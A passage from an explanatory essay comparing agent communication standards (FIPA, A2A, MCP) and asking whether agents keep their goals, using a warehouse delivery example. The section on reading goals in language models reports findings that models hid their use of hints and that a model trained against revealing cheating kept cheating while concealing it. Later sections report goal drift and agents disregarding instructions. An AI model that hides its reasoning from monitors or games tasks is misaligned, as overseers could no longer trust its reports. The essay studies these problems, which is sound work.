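       ( (believe robot delivered) || (believe robot impossible) ) ) )
```

This is slightly stricter than FIPA's rule, because SPIN's "until" requires the robot to form one of the two beliefs eventually. If the claim held, a checker would have proved that the robot keeps its goal. But Singh's objection that persistence need not lead to action would still apply, because MABLE doesn't require the robot's program to consult its set of intentions before deciding what to do.

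Wooldridge and colleagues also wrote a contract net with a task manager and two bidders, in about 250 lines. Checking each of two properties took about six minutes on a PC with a 500 MHz processor and 256 MB of memory. One property was that somebody would eventually get the advertised task. This property should fail for the printed program, in which the task has size 10 and each bidder randomly draws a capacity of 8, 10 or 15. If both draw 8, both refuse and nobody gets the task.

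The other property was that the task would eventually be performed at a different reward. Its formula only compares the offered reward, which is 5, with a variable that the program sets to 65,535 before it processes any bid. The formula is therefore true even if nobody does the work. A model checker tests the formula its user wrote, so an outsider must also read the formula to rely on the result.

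MABLE has larger limits too. A system must be finite and closed, with no outside input while it runs, so a developer has to model the surroundings as another agent. Beliefs about other agents' beliefs quickly multiply the number of states. A firm also would not normally run its robots on MABLE programs. Wooldridge and colleagues planned to generate Java code from verified MABLE programs, and thought one could then "plausibly (if not entirely accurately)" claim that the Java system followed FIPA's definitions.

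Other researchers have checked programs written in languages that developers already use for agents. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, present the first comprehensive approach to verifying programs in languages built on beliefs, desires and intentions. A layer between the agent language and the model checker translates the meaning of an agent's program into the checker's framework. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* defines what messages do in one such language, AgentSpeak, by extending the rules that determine how its programs run. In AgentSpeak an intention is a plan that the agent is carrying out, so it has more influence on behaviour than an entry in MABLE's set. But these definitions cover only agents written in AgentSpeak.

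A checker can also examine a dialogue without considering what the agents believe or intend. In *Model Checking Agent Dialogues*, Walton writes the permitted exchanges in a lightweight protocol language and checks them with SPIN. He reports a high success rate in detecting failures but describes the results as early. This kind of check could find a dialogue in which each side waits for the other, as EBook and Alice did. It examines the protocol before anyone uses it, but doesn't establish that a particular robot will follow it.

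In *Communicative commitments model checking and complexity*, Bentahar and his co-authors add public commitments to CTL, a standard logic for the possible futures of a program, and report how the difficulty of checking them grows with the size of the system. If the checker has a list of all the system's states, the time needed grows only polynomially with the length of the list, as it does for CTL without commitments. But developers write programs rather than lists of states, and the list can be enormous. Ten robots with ten local states each can have 10 billion joint states. For systems described as programs that run side by side, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain CTL, and nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems. Checking commitments in advance is therefore no harder than checking other CTL properties, but large systems remain hard to check.

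### Reading goals in language models

An agent built on a language model doesn't normally have a set of intentions to inspect. The model computes each next step from the text of its instructions, earlier messages and notes, using billions of numerical weights, so nobody can check the calculations for every run. But many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act. At ten o'clock, such an agent might write that a new order pays more and that box017 can wait. A monitor that read this could warn the scheduler two hours before a missed deadline would show the problem.

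Research since 2025 suggests that a model's written reasoning is useful but incomplete. In one set of experiments, researchers added hints about the answers to test questions, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. In another, researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A standard that used written reasoning as the test of sincerity could have the same effect, because developers would train their agents to pass.

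Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise patterns in the numbers inside a model as it runs. Some probes can distinguish honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones in the researchers' own tests, but they may not work on a different model or task. In a 2025 exercise, researchers trained a model to conceal an objective and challenged several teams to find it. Teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. One exercise is limited evidence, but it suggests that access matters for language models much as it does for ordinary programs.

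A probe doesn't remove the grounding problem. To train one that detects whether an agent still holds a goal, researchers need examples of agents that hold it and agents that have dropped it, and somebody has to label them. Unlike FIPA, though, researchers can test whether the labels are good. If a pattern inside the model predicted hours ahead whether box017 would arrive, and the agent abandoned the delivery when researchers suppressed that pattern, that would be much better evidence of a persistent goal than an entry in a set.

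These methods may make it possible to check what an agent intends, but mainly for the agent's developer. The scheduler's firm will rarely have access to the internals of another firm's model, and some providers show even their own customers only a summary of the model's written reasoning. An outside auditor could inspect the model for both firms, but would have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed the model.

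### Evidence that would decide the matter

FIPA's definitions, and the duties that Smith and Cohen added, would become enforceable if checkers in different organisations could separately examine the same agents, agree on which still held their goals, and use those verdicts to predict what the agents did next. The predictions are needed because any two checkers would agree about an entry in a MABLE set, even one that has no effect on the robot.

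Labrou and Finin's approach would be easier to defend if evidence showed that deadlines and progress reports catch most dropped goals in time to find another robot, and harder to defend if it showed that agents often send every report on time while doing nothing.

Public commitments let observers judge an agent without knowing what it intends, as long as they can agree on whether it has done what it owed. Records of real disputes could show how often observers agree, and how often a creditor suffers a loss, like the hospital's, that an earlier warning would have prevented and compensation can't repair.

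A single experiment could test all of these views. Researchers could build a hundred delivery agents and secretly make twenty of them drop a job when a better one arrives. One group of checkers would get the code or the model's internals, another could run tests, and a third would see only the messages. If the group with only the messages identified nearly all twenty before the jobs' deadlines passed, there would be little need for a standard to mention intentions. If only the group with the code did, a firm could enforce a rule on persistence against another firm only if it had the right to inspect that firm's agents.

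## Do the missing checks cause failures in working systems?

Inspecting another firm's agents would be expensive, and many firms would refuse to allow it. It would be worthwhile only if agents that drop or misread goals cause failures that cheaper measures miss. People who want the standard to cover follow-through should expect such failures in working systems. Labrou and Finin would expect more trouble from ordinary incompatibilities, like the differences in parsing and naming that kept KQML systems from working together. We can look for both kinds of problem in two generations of systems: platforms built on FIPA's standard, and agents built on language models, which have newer protocols.

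### What a FIPA platform enforces

JADE is a free Java toolkit, first developed at Telecom Italia, for building agents that follow FIPA's standard. Its designers deliberately kept its model of an agent simple so that developers could comply with FIPA without adopting a particular theory of how agents reason. According to the documentation, JADE's message classes store a message in FIPA's structure, convert it to and from bytes, and match incoming messages against a pattern. They include nothing for beliefs or intentions. A program can also keep a list of its conversations and pick out messages that belong to none of them. Other JADE classes handle the standard interaction protocols and can flag a reply that arrives out of order.

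If a robot's developer writes the line that sends "agree" but forgets the code for the delivery, JADE will still send a well-formed message with the right conversation identifier. The scheduler's program will accept it as a valid next step in the request protocol and wait for a report. The robot will not move box017, even though both programs pass every check the platform can make.

### An add-on that used the mental definitions

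France Telecom later built an extension for JADE that did apply FIPA's logic. Pautret (2006), in *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, describes how it interprets an incoming message:

1. It creates a statement that the receiver believes the sender has just performed the act.
2. It applies a table of principles to this statement. One principle derives the act's preconditions and rational effect, and others can change the agent's beliefs or start an action.
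3. It does the same with each new statement until none are left or no principle applies. It stores any that remain as beliefs.
4. If a statement turns out to be false, for example because of an inconsistency, it sends "not-understood".

A robot with this add-on could therefore work out from a request to deliver box017 that the scheduler intends the delivery. The programmer's settings determine whether the robot adopts that intention. France Telecom had once wanted every agent to follow its cooperation rule, but here each developer decides whether an agent cooperates.

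The add-on blocks some misuse that JADE alone would allow, such as sending an "inform" message whose content is an action instead of a statement. It also lets an agent answer queries from its stored beliefs without extra code. But in Pautret's example, a basic agent that is told the temperature is 10, and then that it is 11, may still answer 10 when asked. The formal logic does not include the fact that a new reading replaces an old one, so the programmer has to add it.

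A change of goal could cause the same trouble. If the scheduler's goal changes from having the box at (12, 19) to having it at (12, 20), a robot programmed only with the logic of messages may not infer that the new destination replaces the old one. The developer has to supply that knowledge for each kind of job.

The add-on also has no planner, so a developer who wants the agent to work out for itself how to reach a goal has to add one. Version 1.0 lacks "proxy" and "propagate", the two acts for forwarding messages. Pautret expects agents built this way to work together better because they conform to the actual meaning of their messages, but his guide is a programmer's manual and gives no measurements to support this.

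### Gaps that a reviewer found

Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, examined FIPA's specifications five years after they became standards. Several of his criticisms concern what happens to a goal after an agent has sent it:

- The sender receives no information that the intended effect of its message has come about.
- FIPA has no basic commands for polling or checking on another agent.
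- "Cancel" applies to a single act that takes time, but a subscription consists of many acts that are each over in an instant. The request that started it is already complete, so strictly there is nothing to cancel.
- Nothing links the different layers of a message, which makes it hard for software to check that a "request" actually contains an action.

FIPA's request protocol ends with a report, which partly answers the first criticism. But the hospital waiting for blood would still have needed the missing command for checking.

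Poslad's summary table lists the subscribe protocol as one the initiator cannot cancel, although FIPA's standard allows cancellation. If a specialist could think this, developers could too. One firm's subscriber might then send cancellations to another firm's agent that has no code to handle them.

FIPA considered filling some of these gaps, but its discussions did not lead to a standard. According to Poslad, its members discussed several times whether to specify how a receiver should interpret a sender's intentions. In the early 2000s they also discussed rules for what should happen when an agent does something possible but forbidden, which is close to what Singh wanted from commitments.

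Poslad also defends FIPA's use of standard replies. Messages such as "refuse", "failure" and "not-understood" mean the same thing in every application, whereas conventional protocols each have their own response codes. A program that coordinates several services can therefore handle a refusal to book a room and a refusal to move a box in the same way.

His criticisms come from analysing the specifications, so they show where a goal could get lost but not how often it does. He also points out that most research on multi-agent systems had produced systems in which one developer wrote all the agents. As with Tambe's helicopters, a lack of failures in such systems would be weak evidence about what happens between firms.

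In the early 2000s, the Agentcities project connected FIPA platforms that different organisations ran in many cities. This came closer to the conditions that worry the standard's critics. To trace a failure on such a network to a dropped goal, somebody would have to examine the program that stopped sending messages as well as the message log.

### How A2A describes a job

Google created the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a newer standard that, like FIPA's, is meant to let agents from different makers work together. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reported in August 2026 that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation. Its specification treats agents as opaque, meaning they cooperate without showing one another their thoughts, plans or tools. Labrou and Finin took this position against FIPA in 1997.

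An A2A message has no performative. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, lists a "role" field that shows only whether the message comes from the client or the server. The content can be text, a file or structured data. A scheduler's request, its correction of an address and its question about progress can look the same to software that doesn't read the text. The designers may have seen no need for FIPA's 22 types of act because language models can read it.

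A2A instead puts its structure into the "task", a record that the server creates when it takes on work. The record contains an identifier, a status, any results, the message history and optional extra data. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation lists nine possible states: submitted, working, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, waiting for further input, waiting for authentication, and unknown.

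The "rejected" state lets an agent report a change of mind, which FIPA's request protocol does not. An agent can use it at the start or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed", so a robot can report that it has abandoned the box017 order for a better one. But if an agent stops without reporting it, the status can remain "working".

The client can request the current status at any time, subscribe to a stream of updates or have the server send notifications to a web address. The hospital could send a query at ten o'clock and get an answer. But the server's software can answer from the stored record without running the language model that is supposed to do the work. A status of "working" may mean that the agent is busy with the delivery, or only that the record has not changed since eight.

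A2A also deals with one of the mismatches that Chopra and Singh studied. Once a task is completed, failed, canceled or rejected, it accepts no more messages and, according to A2A's *life of a task*, cannot restart. A client that wants more work must start a new interaction, which can refer to the old task. A late message therefore cannot restart a canceled delivery, much as in Chopra and Singh's closed transactions. The server must also send every subscriber the same events in the same order, so two observers of a task should agree on its state.

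### box017 as two A2A tasks

These improvements apply to one task at a time. The table shows the case in which j passes the delivery to k and i then changes its mind.

| Step | What happens | Task between i and j | Task between j and k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i asks j to deliver box017 | working | – |
| 2 | j asks k to deliver it | working | working |
| 3 | i cancels, and j stops its own work | canceled | working |
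| 4 | j sends k nothing | canceled | working |
| 5 | k delivers the box | canceled | completed |

Both records are accurate, and k has again made a trip that nobody wanted. A2A requires j's and k's servers to return only the tasks that a client may see, so i normally cannot see the second task. In its message to k, j could include the first task's identifier, but k would also need to know which server holds that task and have permission to read it. The specification does not require j to link the two tasks.

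Even between i and j, the server will attempt a cancellation, but success "is not guaranteed", and the server may return an error if the task cannot be stopped at its current stage. Unlike FIPA's "inform-done", the reply shows the task's updated status, so i can at least see whether j still lists the delivery as active.

Developers could use extensions to add what is missing. An agent can publish an extension and mark it as required, and clients must then understand it and comply. A warehouse could define an extension that records who first wanted a delivery, when the goal lapses and which other tasks depend on it. A required extension is stronger than FIPA's "X-" fields, which a compliant agent could ignore, but it would work only if every agent in the chain supported it.

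### Tool calls in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects applications built on language models to tools and data. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a client calls a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". This resembles the remote procedure calls that the early agent researchers wanted to replace. A language model can choose among unfamiliar tools by reading their descriptions, so it has less trouble with such calls than older programs did. But the call doesn't include the user's goal, so a tool that finds ten pages about otters can't determine whether the user was looking for the animal or for a brand of phone case.

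Since the revision of 28 July 2026, each MCP request carries all the information the protocol needs, and the protocol no longer keeps a session between calls. The request includes the name and version of the client's software, but has no standard place to identify the person who wanted the result. If a server has to remember something between calls, the project recommends that it issue a handle, which the model passes back in its next call. The model has to keep track of both that handle and why it made the call.

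For slow jobs, a server can return a task instead of an immediate result. The same revision moved this feature from the core protocol into an extension, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five states: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed. The server must store the task durably before it returns the identifier, and clients should store the identifier so they can resume after a crash. These rules protect the record of the job but do not require whatever runs behind the server to keep trying to complete it.

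A client that checks only a task's status can also miss a failure. A server uses "failed" only for errors in the underlying message protocol. If a delivery tool runs normally and returns an error because the aisle is blocked, the task's status is "completed". The client has to read the result to detect that box017 has not moved.

Cancellation is weaker than in A2A. The server must acknowledge a cancellation but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The client may delete everything it stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. If the server carries on, a robot could deliver a box that the client's software no longer has a record of ordering.

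| | FIPA-ACL | A2A | MCP with the Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the sender asks | A typed act, such as "request", with the action as content | A message with no type of act | A tool's name and arguments |
| States of the job | Observers infer them from the messages | Nine, including "unknown" | Five |
| Asking whether work continues | No suitable act after an agreement | A status query at any time | A status query at any time |
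| When the client cancels | The participant reports success or failure | The server attempts it and returns the task's status | The server acknowledges, but need not stop |
| When the agent changes its mind | No suitable step in the request protocol | "Rejected", even after work has begun | No separate state |
| Deadline for the work | None, since "reply-by" limits only the next answer | No standard field | None, since the time limit applies to the task's record |
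| The goal's originator | No standard field | No standard field | Only the client's software has a field |
| Comparing goals across agents | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |

The newer protocols make a job's progress much easier to follow than FIPA's did, but they add nothing for cross-checking. A2A returns an error if the two sides use incompatible versions of the protocol. It has no similar check that both sides are referring to the same delivery. The closest feature is the state in which a task waits for more input. A robot could use it to ask which wall the coordinates start from, but only if it detects that there are two possibilities.

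### What goes wrong among language-model agents

For an early version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Pan and colleagues had experts annotate how five open-source multi-agent systems handled 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the study found 14 types of failure in three groups: poor design and specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result.

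Cemri and colleagues (2025) extended the work to seven systems, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They called the classification MAST. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection contains 1,642 traces, each a record of a run, and that a language model labelled them. Using a model made the larger collection possible, but each label is one model's judgement of what went wrong.

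*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives rates for these types of failure. It presents them as results from its own agents, but they may come from the original study, so they are best treated as a rough guide. The last two columns below are inferences about what a check could have done, not experimental findings.

| Failure | Share of failures | Would a rule on keeping goals help? | Would comparing goals help? |
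|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disregards explicit instructions | 11.8% | Probably not | Yes, if it misunderstood them |
| An agent accepts faulty output as correct | 9.1% | No | No, somebody has to examine the output |
| An agent proceeds despite an ambiguity | 6.8% | No | Yes, if the comparison covers the unclear point |
| An agent stops before the task is complete | 6.2% | Yes, if it knows that work remains | Perhaps, if it misjudged what counts as complete |
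| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Yes, if the goal survives the restart | Yes, if another agent still has the original goal |
| An agent disregards another's input | 1.9% | No | Sometimes |

These six types make up 38.0% of the failures. One of them can be caught only if somebody examines the output. The other five make up 28.9%, so the two checks could have caught at most that share. The eight remaining types might add to it. If the rates are roughly right, comparing goals looks more useful than a rule about keeping them, because stopping early and restarting together account for only 8.4%.

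However, failures with the same label can have different causes. An agent that stops early may have dropped its goal, wrongly believed it had finished, or reached a time limit. FIPA's definition of a persistent goal would forbid only the first.

The way researchers choose their cases also limits the evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification based on multi-round discussions between agents, but it focuses on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Suppose an agent never asked about an ambiguity in 30 of 100 failed runs. If the same happened in 30 of 100 successful runs, the missing question would not explain the failures, so a study would have to examine both failures and successes to tell whether it does.

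Some systems fail because of badly formatted output, before goals become relevant. *MASLab* (2025) analysed AgentVerse running on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. One step in AgentVerse requires the model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. Malformed output caused 52.89% of the errors on the MMLU-Pro test questions and 57.44% on MATH. Neither a rule on persistence nor a comparison of goals would have fixed these errors. The rates are not typical, because the researchers chose AgentVerse for its unusual results and the model is small by current standards. They still support Labrou and Finin's view that ordinary incompatibilities can do more damage than disagreements over intentions.

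The wasted delivery of box017 would be hard to find in any of these collections if each agent's part of the run looked correct. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. It recommends checks at the handoffs between agents, with feedback sent to somebody who can act on it. At the handoff from j to k, such a check would have to pass i's change of mind on to k, not just confirm that k received the order.

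### Agents that drift from their goals

Arike, Donoway, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) measured persistence more directly in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They defined "goal drift" as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. They measured how far each agent's behaviour moved from a neutral baseline when it met competing goals in its surroundings, and when it had first pursued a different goal as a means to an end.

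The baseline matters because an agent can make poor choices without having lost its goal. Suppose a purchasing agent should always buy from the supplier with the lowest emissions, and does so in 95% of cases when nothing distracts it. If that falls to 70% after a long period of cutting costs, the drop of 25 percentage points suggests drift, but the original 5% of mistakes do not. Researchers can use this approach to study whether an agent keeps a goal, without having to decide which part of its program or network contains the goal.

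Arike and colleagues found that all the agents they tested drifted further from their goals when they had to adapt over a long time and when they were under adversarial pressure. More and less capable agents differed widely in how well they kept to their goals. The researchers also varied the conditions to look for a cause, and found evidence that agents increasingly followed patterns in the earlier text as it grew longer. An agent that has spent hours cutting costs may therefore keep doing so because the earlier text records it cutting costs.

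FIPA's definition rules out this kind of drift. But the agent already had an instruction to pursue the goal, so also telling it to keep the goal might not help much. Smith and Cohen's requirement that an agent notify its partner when it gives up a goal might not help either, because a drifting agent may never have decided to give up its goal. In A2A, its task would still have the status "working".

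Cross-checking might work better. The scheduler could periodically ask a purchasing agent to state its current goal and compare the answer with the original, which would at least make the goal appear again near the end of the agent's text. A test would have to compare agents' stated goals with their subsequent actions, because an agent may repeat its instructions perfectly while it continues to cut costs.

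*Technical Report* tested agents from 2025 or earlier, so its results can't give a rate for current systems. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reuses that report's code to study how pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. It also cites a simulation in which even capable models managing a vending-machine business could fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. These failures may have causes other than drift, such as an arithmetic mistake that the agent never corrects.

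### Checks that developers have added

The simplest remedy is to give agents clearer roles and organise their work better. Pan and colleagues tried both and found that they were not enough on their own. In the later study, Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough either, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly structured organisation. That 2025 conclusion is a prediction about future models and needs to be tested on them.

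*Think Locally, Explain Globally* describes a system that investigates problems step by step. The language model reasons about causes, while an ordinary program tracks the state, detects when the work is finished and verifies results. This is a practical way to make a goal persist, because the program can keep a job open even if the model stops working on it. The paper claims that the design eliminates design and verification failures, which together make up 67.7% of the failures it counts. But that figure measures how often those failures occurred without the design. The program can also wrongly detect that a job is finished, so measuring the gain requires comparing how many tasks are completed with and without the design.

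In *The Six Sigma Agent*, several agents do the same step and their consensus decides the result. If each of five agents is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only about 0.12% of cases. This takes five times as much computation. The errors will not be independent if the goal is unclear. Five copies of a robot could all measure from the north wall and agree on the wrong place, because none of them has queried the scheduler about which wall to use.

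*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns that developers could make unreliable systems look trustworthy by adding superficial monitoring without meaningful validation. For example, a screen that lists every delivery as "working" would give false reassurance if it only repeated the status that each robot's own software had stored.
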